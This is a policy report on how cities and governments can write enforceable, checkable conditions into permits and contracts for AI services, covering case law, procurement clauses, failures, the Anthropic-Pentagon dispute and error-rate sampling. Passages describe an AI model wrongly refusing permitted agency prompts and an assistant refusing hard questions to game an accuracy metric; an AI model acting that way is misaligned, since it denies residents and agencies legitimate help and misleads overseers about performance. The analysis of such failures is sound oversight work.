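California cities have more power over property they own and manage. San Francisco owns its international airport, which lies outside the city in San Mateo County. In September 2025 the airport granted Waymo a permit with three phases. Waymo first had to operate with a specialist in the driver's seat, then carry employees without one, before it could serve the public. The permit also required Waymo to let the airport track its cars and to report on its operations. The city could not impose conditions like these on Market Street.

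The permit is legal because the state left airports the authority to issue it. CPUC rules prohibit charter carriers, the category that includes Waymo, from operating at an airport without the airport's authorization. Los Angeles's airports require commercial operators to sign license agreements, and the city's transport department has advised the airports on what data to request from robotaxi companies. San Diego's transit board wanted to bar driverless cars from serving travelers at the city's airport (Times of San Diego (2026)).

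The city usually cannot claim the same rights over its streets as over its airport. Courts generally treat streets as property that the government holds for everyone's use, and directing traffic on them as regulation. California has reserved most of that regulation for the state. An airport terminal is more like a shopping center, whose owner can decide which cars may wait at the door.

### When a government acts as a buyer or owner

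American federal courts call this distinction the market participant doctrine. When a government buys, sells or manages property much as a private business would, it is free from some of the limits that apply when it regulates. These limits include the constitutional rule against discriminating in favor of local business and, unless Congress has made clear that its law covers a state's own purchases, federal preemption.

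The Supreme Court developed the idea in cases about ordinary trade. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), it allowed South Dakota to sell cement from a state-owned plant to its own residents first during a shortage, as a private supplier might favor its regular customers. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), it allowed Boston to require that city residents perform at least half of the work on construction projects the city paid for, although Boston could not have ordered every private builder in the city to do the same.

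The market participant doctrine covers only the government's own transaction. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before shipping it out. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that Alaska participated in the timber market but was using the sale to control the separate business of processing. A similar limit applies to penalties. Wisconsin refused to buy from any company with three federal labor violations in five years, and in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) the Court treated this as punishment for breaking labor law, which only the federal government could impose. In 1993, however, the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a labor agreement for its cleanup of Boston Harbor, because a private owner might have wanted the same agreement to get that project finished.

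The case closest to a transport permit is *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013). The Port of Los Angeles required trucking companies that collected cargo there to sign what it called concession agreements. Among other things, the companies had to display a phone number for complaints and submit a plan for parking their trucks off the street. The port argued that it was managing its property like any landlord, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal trucking law preempted these two requirements. The port's argument failed because terminals that admitted trucks without an agreement committed a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, and a private landlord can't impose criminal penalties. A city that wants courts to treat it as an owner should therefore enforce its conditions by collecting damages or ending the contract.

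Many lower courts now ask whether the government is really trying to obtain goods or services efficiently, and whether the condition is narrow enough to show this. A city that buys an assistant to answer questions about benefits would probably pass if it required accurate answers and records of the conversations. If it refused to buy from any developer whose other products gave bad medical advice, the condition would start to look like regulation, as Wisconsin's did.

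A city can use the doctrine against some federal laws, but generally not against its own state, which created the city and can forbid it to buy or license something. Congress can also restrict state purchasing if it does so clearly. Federal vehicle safety law instead lets states require a higher standard for vehicles they obtain for their own use, though it otherwise bars them from setting their own performance standards where a federal one exists.

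### Limits on the conditions themselves

An authority with clear power over a permit still cannot attach whatever conditions it likes. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it was free to refuse the benefit.

The best-known cases concern land. James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a small beach house in California with a larger one. The state's Coastal Commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their beach, reasoning that the bigger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the condition had nothing to do with that problem, since people already walking on the beach could see the ocean. *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added that what the government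 demands must be roughly proportional to the harm the project would cause. These tests apply to demands for property, and courts might not extend them to a scooter permit, but any authority can still use them to check its conditions. For example, a cap on a scooter company's fleet addresses crowded sidewalks, but making the company pay for a new library would not.

Companies can challenge data-sharing conditions under their own right against unreasonable searches, which is separate from the claim that a scooter rider lost in federal court. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) because hotel owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker for review before facing punishment. Robotaxi and AI companies could raise the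 same objection to a permit that demanded records on the spot. Allowing a short appeal before any penalty would largely answer that objection.

European law sets comparable limits on different legal grounds. A concession's requirements must be linked to its subject and proportionate, and the Court of Justice has applied similar principles to ordinary public contracts. In 2012 it held that a Dutch province could ask for coffee grown under fair conditions in its vending machines, but should have listed the criteria instead of demanding particular fair-trade labels. In 2014 it considered a contract to digitize documents for the city of Dortmund, where German rules would have forced a Polish subcontractor to pay its workers in Poland a German minimum wage. The court held that this went further than protecting workers required, because living costs in Poland were different. Under these principles,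 a European city could require an AI assistant to pass a test on the city's own benefit rules, but would have a weak case for accepting only one organization's certificate.

### Rules about a chatbot's words

An AI assistant produces language, so a requirement about its behavior may also be a rule about speech. In the United States, courts are very suspicious of government rules that depend on what someone says. New York could not order a newspaper to stop giving wrong advice about tips, so its power to give a chatbot that order needs explaining.

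The simplest legal basis for setting conditions on a city's website chatbot is that the chatbot speaks for the city, and governments may choose their own messages. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Supreme Court let Texas refuse a license plate design showing the Confederate flag because the plates carried the state's own speech. A city that pays a company to explain housing law can presumably insist on a correct explanation. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) supports this, since it allowed the federal government to fund family planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion.

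A condition may govern only the service it is attached to. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution to receive federal money for fighting HIV. The requirement controlled what the groups said outside the funded program, with their own money. A city could therefore require its benefits assistant to avoid recommending political candidates, but could not make the developer apply that rule to the chatbot sold to everyone else.

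A permit for a private service is harder to defend. Suppose a city required a license for any company offering residents an AI tenant adviser, and the license barred advice the city considered misleading. The company would be speaking for itself, and a court might treat the permit as a license to speak. Requirements to disclose plain facts, such as that the user is talking to a machine, are more likely to be upheld because courts review factual disclosures in commercial dealings more leniently.

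All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's suit against the company Character.AI over her son's death, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that it does. Even if the output is not the company's speech, users have a right to receive information, so a city should expect a challenge to any permit condition that singles out particular opinions.

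### Federal limits on state AI laws

States and cities must also consider what the federal government may forbid. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim as the limit. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also put some federal broadband money at risk for states with burdensome laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the order also asked Trump's advisers to propose a statute that would.

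That proposal was to leave several subjects to the states, including child safety and "state government procurement and use of AI". The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 kept the exception for a state's own use of AI, both in procurement and in services such as policing and public education. The exception limits the proposed statute but does not stop the task force from suing over a purchasing rule.

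Cities are legally part of their states' governments, so the exception would probably cover a city's contract for a benefits assistant. It would be much less likely to cover a permit that a city required of private companies offering AI services on their own account. Such a permit would regulate the market, and the administration wants only the federal government to do that.

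## What do governments already write into contracts for AI services?

Governments can set conditions on an AI service most securely when they buy it, so most existing conditions are terms in procurement contracts. The European Union, Australia and the United States have published standard terms for their agencies. These cover records, testing and data ownership in some detail, but rarely specify how accurate the AI system must be.

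### The European Union's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a schedule that a public body can choose to attach to its main contract with an AI supplier. The Commission calls them a working document rather than its official position. They follow the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

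| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the clauses leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep the assessment up to date | The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Testing | Test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance | Which metrics and thresholds |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging, keep the logs it controls during the contract and hand them over at the end | Whether the buyer can see the logs in real time |
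| Human oversight | Design the system so that staff can override its output or stop it | Any more specific measures |
| Accuracy | Achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" | The level |
| Correction | Correct any breach immediately and inform the buyer | Any payment for the harm |

The audit powers are the strongest part. The public body may audit the supplier once a calendar year and again after any "substantial modification" of the system. It can send an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds defects, the public body sets a deadline for correcting them, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The public body pays the auditor even when the supplier has failed, but in that case it doesn't have to cover the supplier's own costs.

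The drafting has two gaps. First, the duty to correct defects by the deadline covers breaches of obligations "under this article", meaning the audit article. A supplier could argue that the duty doesn't cover an inaccurate system, and a city could prevent this by writing "under this agreement". Second, the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the supplier planned in its first assessment. A supplier that lists regular updates in advance might therefore replace the AI model without giving the city a right to another audit that year. The photo fraud on Uber's London service began with a change to Uber's software, so a city would want the right to audit after any change of model.

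An assistant that explains the rules for benefits but doesn't decide who gets them would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a light version for systems that are not high-risk. When the Commission first published the clauses in 2023, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, found that the light version lacked the high-risk version's default clauses on quality management, corrective action and audits. A buyer who starts from the light version may never learn that these clauses exist. Yet New York's chatbot for business owners showed how much harm an assistant can do by explaining the rules wrongly.

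### Australia's clauses for suppliers that use AI

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, also publishes model AI clauses. Some cover the purchase of an AI system. Others cover suppliers that use AI while doing ordinary work for the government, which the EU clauses mostly don't address. These suppliers need the buyer's approval to use AI, must keep records of the use and remain responsible for the quality of the work.

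A 2025 case shows why a government might want an approval clause. The consultancy Deloitte charged Australia's employment department about A$440,000 for a report on the system that applies penalties to people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte corrected it, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The department said that the report's recommendations still stood. Under an approval clause, the department would have known that the references needed checking, but someone would still have had to check them.

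### American federal terms

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent federal agencies a memorandum on buying AI. It says contracts must prohibit suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. Contracts must also protect the agency from dependence on one supplier, for instance by making its data easy to move.

The memorandum on use applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, keep people in charge and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must generally stop using the system. These duties fall on the agency, so its contracts must require the supplier to provide the information it needs to meet them. As in Europe, the stricter requirements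 probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that only explains the rules.

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", the developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these principles and failed to correct the problem, the supplier pays the cost of shutting the system down. OMB's guidance of December 2025 requires suppliers to provide documentation about the model and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

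The truth-seeking principle is close to the rule a benefits office would want, and unlike most of the EU clauses it concerns the answers themselves. The neutrality principle also has a reasonable purpose, since officials should not rely on a model whose developer has hidden a political slant in it. But it is hard to enforce because it covers only what developers do intentionally, and a test could show that a model's answers lean one way without showing that the developer intended it. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma and gives none from the other side, so suppliers may reasonably suspect that each administration will define neutrality for itself.

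The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, spent most of 2026 writing a clause for AI purchases. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to include the clause in all contracts for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden any other contract terms on AI, including the seller's terms of service. A revised draft in June had a narrower title that covered only data within large language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

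Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected in August to the neutrality principles in GSA's revised AI clause and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA issued the final clause around the start of October as a "deviation" from its purchasing regulations, which let it act before a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause included some changes industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

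### What state contracts contain

Most American benefits offices belong to states and counties, which these federal terms do not bind. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) categorized the 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts signed by California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77 percent were boilerplate, meaning standard terms such as those on natural disasters or on who pays if a third party sues.

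The table adds approximate counts calculated from their percentages.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 2,904 | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 91 | 0.4 |
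| Everything else | 12.3% | 464 | 2.2 |

Contracts therefore averaged less than one provision on transparency and less than half of one on fairness. Some probably had several, so many others must have had none.

The percentages are a rough measure. One clause giving the state full audit rights would be more useful than five vague promises of openness, and a long contract can have a low share of transparency provisions because it has a lot of boilerplate. The share of contracts with at least one enforceable audit right would be more informative. The memo's introduction refers to thousands of contracts, but the percentages come from the 215. The three states also cannot represent all fifty, although Utah's contracts matter beyond Utah because it often negotiates agreements that other states then use.

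In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and agrees on the terms, and other governments buy under the same contract. Of more than 600 state AI contracts that the Electronic Privacy Information Center collected, more than four in five came through a single cooperative program, NASPO ValuePoint. The average contract lasted seven years. If the first state leaves out audit rights, dozens of others may go without them for years. Improving a few master agreements would also improve many contracts with little extra work.

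### Can a buyer act as a regulator?

The EU clauses include the audit rights that many of these American contracts probably lack, but they are weak on accuracy. The accuracy article refers to an annex that only instructs the buyer to "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article "an empty shell". The annex on robustness and cybersecurity is almost as bare. It lists the kinds of attack a system should resist but not how well it must resist them. Sanchez-Graells concluded that the 2025 update had changed almost nothing of substance.

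Suppose a city leaves the accuracy annex blank, tests its new assistant with 200 questions and gets 176 correct answers, or 88 percent. If the city complains that this is poor, the supplier can reply that 88 percent is appropriate for such a difficult task, and the contract has no figure to settle the dispute. If the city had written 95 percent in the annex and specified the test, the supplier would have needed 190 correct answers and would clearly be in breach.

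Sanchez-Graells doubts that most public bodies could fill in the annex well. To choose a number, such as a minimum level of accuracy, a buyer has to know what is technically possible and how to measure it, and it usually learns both from suppliers. It may refer to technical standards instead, but he argues that the process for writing them does not reliably protect the public. Or it may ask each bidder to propose its own level of accuracy. In both cases the public body becomes a "rule-taker" that accepts rules others have written. The few public bodies with enough expertise to write good requirements would hardly need the model clauses, while the rest might sign them and assume they had dealt with the problem. He wants an independent authority to approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

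Defenders of model clauses make more modest claims. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as a helpful reference point for public bodies and companies. Kim and Kesari argue that standard clauses make it easier for officials to ask the right questions, save negotiating time and show small suppliers what to expect. States can also adopt them under their existing powers, without a new law. No central office could sensibly write one accuracy requirement for a translation tool, a fraud detector and a benefits assistant.

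Public bodies can also pool their expertise, which partly answers the point about rule-takers. The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies. Suppliers may not sit on its procurement committee. San José requires suppliers of high-risk systems to complete a fact sheet on each system's training data, performance and update procedures, which city staff review before testing the system. Kim and Kesari want states to require such fact sheets for every award and renewal.

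Sanchez-Graells is right about accuracy, because a blank annex protects nobody. But the duties to keep logs, submit to audits and correct faults do not depend on the annexes, and they would improve on most of the American contracts. Kim and Kesari call the EU clauses a "proven" template, but their evidence covers what American contracts lack, not whether European agencies that used the clauses bought better systems. The most practical remedy, which Sanchez-Graells mentions himself, is a library of fully written options for each annex. Cities that run similar benefits assistants could then share one accuracy requirement and improve it over time.

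His proposal for an independent authority resembles California's regulation of robotaxis. Both arrangements pool expertise but could leave cities waiting for a distant agency to act.

### How governments found out that services had failed

The most serious example is from Michigan, where the unemployment agency hired Fast Enterprises in 2013 to build MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. From 2013 to 2015 the system wrongly accused at least 34,000 people. The state reviewed about 22,000 accusations that the computer had made with no human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong.

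According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing, independent audits or disclosure of how the algorithm worked. The people the system accused were the first to notice the problem, some of them when the state took their tax refunds, and their lawyers sued the agency. The remedy came late, and taxpayers paid for most of it. The state paid $20 million to settle a class action, and in 2022 it chose Deloitte to build a replacement for about $78 million over ten years. Kim and Kesari estimate that the failure cost more than $125 million. That figure includes the replacement, although Michigan would have needed some computer system anyway.

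They believe the missing clauses could have revealed the false accusations before they did so much damage. This is plausible, because with an error rate of 93 percent, a random check of just ten accusations would almost certainly have found false ones. But a testing clause only helps if someone reads the results, and the agency had chosen to let the computer accuse people without a human check.

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district introduced Ed, a chatbot that answered students' and parents' questions about grades, attendance and other matters. The start-up AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million. Less than three months later, AllHere ran out of money and furloughed most of its staff. The district, which had paid about $3 million, switched the chatbot off.

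The district had rules on protecting student data. A former AllHere engineer told the education news site The 74 that the chatbot broke them by unnecessarily sending students' personal information to outside companies and processing some of it on servers abroad. If this is correct, the breach came to light because an employee spoke up. Damages would have been worth little, because AllHere went bankrupt that summer. The district could have protected itself better by paying in smaller installments for working software or by requiring a bond, if a start-up could have afforded one.

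About five months after New York City launched its chatbot, journalists found errors in its answers by asking it ordinary questions, which city staff could have done before the launch. The city ran the chatbot on Microsoft's platform, so even a strict contract might have led to a dispute over who was at fault for a wrong answer. Microsoft said it was working with the city to improve the answers. The city kept the chatbot for almost two more years, then ended it when it needed to save money. The errors would have been a better reason, and an accuracy requirement in the contract would have given the city a simple reason to end it in 2024.

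### When the supplier sets the conditions

AI companies also limit what customers, including governments, may do with their models. In 2026 this led to a legal dispute between the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically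 or directly see how the department used the model.

In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to accept.

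When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. The Defense Department made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier but objected to the wider penalties, much as the Supreme Court had when Wisconsin used its purchasing to punish companies for breaking labor law.

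On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable given the company's refusal, and rejected the retaliation claim. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request.

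The judges disagreed partly about what a supplier can do to a model after selling it. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, held that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse certain tasks. These findings can both be true, because a developer that cannot access an installed model still decides how the next version behaves.

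The department's best argument is that a military cannot plan around a product whose maker decides which lawful missions it will support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the appeals ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. This concern applies to contract terms generally. If a company that insists on a use limit risks losing far more than the contract, fewer companies will say openly what their models are unsafe for, which buyers need to know.

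A city has much less power over an AI developer than the Pentagon does, and it may not have a contract with the developer. If a local company runs the city's benefits assistant on another company's model, the developer's usage policy binds the operator, and the developer may be able to change that policy during the contract. The city's contract should require the operator to disclose the policy, give notice of changes and state which document prevails if they conflict. GSA's first draft would have settled such conflicts in the government's favor, but a small city might find that no developer will accept that term.

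Ordinary safety filters can cause problems even when the agency and the vendor have no dispute over principle. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A benefits assistant could fail in the same way if it refused to tell someone whether Medicaid covers methadone, or how a person fleeing a violent partner can keep an address confidential. The city could test the assistant with such questions before launch, and the contract could set a deadline for the operator to fix any wrongful refusals.

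## How can a rule about AI behavior be written so that it can be checked?

Suppose a city hires a company to run an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about benefits, such as who qualifies for food assistance and when to renew a claim. Residents ask it 100,000 questions a month, and the contract's only behavior requirement is "Answers must be accurate." Like a blank accuracy annex in the European model clauses, this requirement can't settle a dispute over a bad answer.

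To make the rule checkable, the city has to decide what counts as an error, who judges, which answers they read, how many errors are too many, and over what period.

### Defining a serious error

GOV.UK Chat, a live British service, uses official guidance to answer questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), its accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest tests to 90 percent. Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question. This definition is strict, but it puts an answer that omits a useful detail in the same category as one that costs somebody money.

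LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) shows the difference. LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax was due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no, leaving out that tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver might owe a lot of tax. When someone with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter heating payment, the chatbot began with a confident "No". That was right only if the person's total income was no more than £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking, but a hurried reader might have stopped at the first line.

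Two graders could easily disagree about the heating answer, so the contract should settle such cases in advance. It could define a serious error as a statement or omission that would cause a resident who acted on the answer to lose a benefit, miss a deadline, owe money or break a rule. It could add that a later caveat does not excuse a wrong first sentence. This standard is demanding, but the company can meet it by stating the condition first.

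A company could also avoid errors by having the assistant refuse difficult questions, much as New York's ride-hail companies improved their utilization rate by locking drivers out. The city should therefore set a minimum answer rate as well, but not one so high that the assistant has to guess. For comparison, GOV.UK Chat answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about British government services and found that they rarely declined to answer.

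### Who judges, and which answers

The graders need to know the benefit rules better than most people who work with them. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on difficult questions about SNAP, the American food assistance program. Those without a chatbot got 49 percent right, while guessing would have scored 20 to 25 percent. The correct answers came from auditors who check SNAP cases for states, and two auditors confirmed each one. The city could do the same, with a third specialist to decide when two disagree. The graders should apply the rules in force on the day of the answer, since benefit rules change.

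The city should choose the answers at random from live use, with an equal chance of selection for each and no input from the company. Graders should read the whole conversation, because testing the assistant with single questions would not measure the service residents use. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) found that AI models' average score on SNAP questions rose from 28 to 53 percent when the models could ask follow-up questions.

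### How many answers to read

Suppose the city wants fewer than 1 percent of answers to contain a serious error. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the chance that 299 randomly chosen answers are all free of serious errors is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5 percent. So if graders find no serious errors in such a sample, the city can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. The total number of answers hardly matters, so 299 would be enough even for a million a month.

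This test is cheap but hard on a good operator, because a single error means failure. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, half the limit, the service will pass less than a quarter of the time. Larger samples allow a few errors and are fairer:

| Answers read | Most serious errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 5% |
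| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | 3% |

A service that makes five errors in 1,000 answers fails the standard in the table, although its observed error rate is 0.5 percent. A service with a true rate of 1 percent would make five or fewer errors in about 7 percent of such samples, and the city has accepted only a 5 percent chance of being fooled. Equivalently, the upper limit of the estimate is about 1.05 percent, which is above the 1 percent limit. The company would reply, also correctly, that its best estimate is half the 1 percent limit.

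The contract therefore has to state which side must prove its case when a sample is inconclusive. Before launch, the company should have to show that the error rate is no more than 1 percent, because it is asking for the public's trust. Afterward, the city should fine the company only if the sample shows that the rate is above 1 percent, which means at least 40 errors in a sample of 3,000. If there are 21 to 39 errors, the city could demand a corrective plan and read more answers.

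The period over which errors are measured also matters. If the city tested every month and accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a service exactly at the limit would have a 46 percent chance of at least one undeserved fine in a year. But a yearly average can hide a bad week. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 0.5 to 6 percent for seven days, about 1,400 residents would get seriously wrong answers, but the yearly average would rise only to about 0.6 percent. A quarterly test, repeated after any significant change to the system, is a reasonable compromise.

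"Answers must be accurate" has now become something like this:

> Each quarter, an assessor hired by the city draws 3,000 answers at random from live use. Two benefits specialists separately check each answer for serious errors under the rules in force that day, and a third settles disagreements. The operator meets the standard if there are 20 errors or fewer, must submit a corrective plan if there are 21 to 39, and pays liquidated damages if there are 40 or more.

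If each specialist needs ten minutes per answer, the reading takes 1,000 hours a quarter, or about two full-time jobs. That is a significant amount of work, but modest relative to 300,000 answers.

At a 1 percent rate, 1,000 residents a month would still get a seriously wrong answer, yet that limit may be too strict for current systems. In October 2026 the best of 50 models on the Vals AI test met 77 percent of the experts' criteria. That score can't be converted into a rate of serious errors, because many criteria cover helpful details. The models were also general-purpose ones without an agency's internal documents. The city should measure its own telephone helpline by the same method before it sets the limit. Otherwise it might shut down an assistant that makes fewer serious errors than its staff.

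### Rare errors and small groups

Some harmful errors are too rare for this test to detect reliably. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells one user in 20,000 that they have no right to appeal. That would mislead five people a month, but a random sample of 3,000 answers would have only a 14 percent chance of including one such case. To show with 95 percent confidence that such errors occur less than once in 10,000 answers, graders would have to read about 30,000 answers and find none.

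It makes sense to focus checks on questions where a wrong answer would cause harm. If only 400 questions a month concern appeals, specialists can find them in the logs and read them all. When they find a wrong answer, the operator should have to look for other residents who received it and send them a correction.

Groups that ask few questions raise a similar problem. If 2 percent of questions are in Vietnamese, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 of them. Even if none of those 60 answers has a serious error, the true rate in Vietnamese could be nearly 5 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the city needs a separate sample of at least 299 Vietnamese questions, which is easy to get when the group asks 6,000 a quarter. If a group asks only 80, graders can read all the answers and correct each mistake, but they can't prove that the rate is below 1 percent. Vals AI had the same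 difficulty with its test, which included only six questions on fraud and three on denied claims.

Test questions can supply some of the missing evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested whether answers depend on how the user writes, using two questions on each of 50 American benefits, one where the person qualifies and one where the person does not. A city could put the same questions to its assistant in several languages and styles. If a group of users is small, the city should also ask why. Rutgers University researchers found that state SNAP websites rarely offer chatbots or help in Spanish, so low use may mean poor access instead of little need.

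### When the model changes

A test result describes the system on the day of the test, and the developer may change the model afterward. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. A year after the first round, only one of its four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name in the same place. Its pattern of bias had changed, and the advantage it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. No single difference passed the strictest statistical test, so the evidence is only for a change in the overall pattern, and Facchini could not tell what had caused it.

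*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes 37 suspected changes in models hosted by seven providers. Its method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to its words and costs about 14 cents a year per model. Of the suspected changes, 34 were in models that anyone can download, so the hosting companies may have altered how they ran them. An operator that runs such a model on its own servers controls the version, which is one argument for doing so.

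Operators can't count on much warning before a provider retires a model. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model whose stated period was six. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none that let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one in its published safety tests. The lack of verification is more a choice than a technical limit, because the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a digital fingerprint.

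The city still shouldn't forbid changes, since GOV.UK Chat became more accurate partly because the underlying models improved. The contract should instead require the operator to do four things:

1. Record the exact model version with every answer, as far as the developer discloses it.
2. Tell the city before changing the model, its standing instructions, its safety filters or the documents it draws on.
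3. Pass a fresh test before the new version answers residents.
4. Run a fixed set of questions every day and report any sudden shift in the answers.

The daily questions matter because the operator can't give notice of a change that the developer hasn't announced. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) lists further remedies, including a return to the earlier model and a right to end the contract if the system's performance drifts. The operator can return to the earlier model only while the developer still offers it. Markham (2026), in *Procuring Trust*, suggests the fair principle that liability should follow control. An operator that switches to a cheaper model should be fully liable for the result, while one whose developer changed the model without telling it might get a short period to repair the service before any fine.

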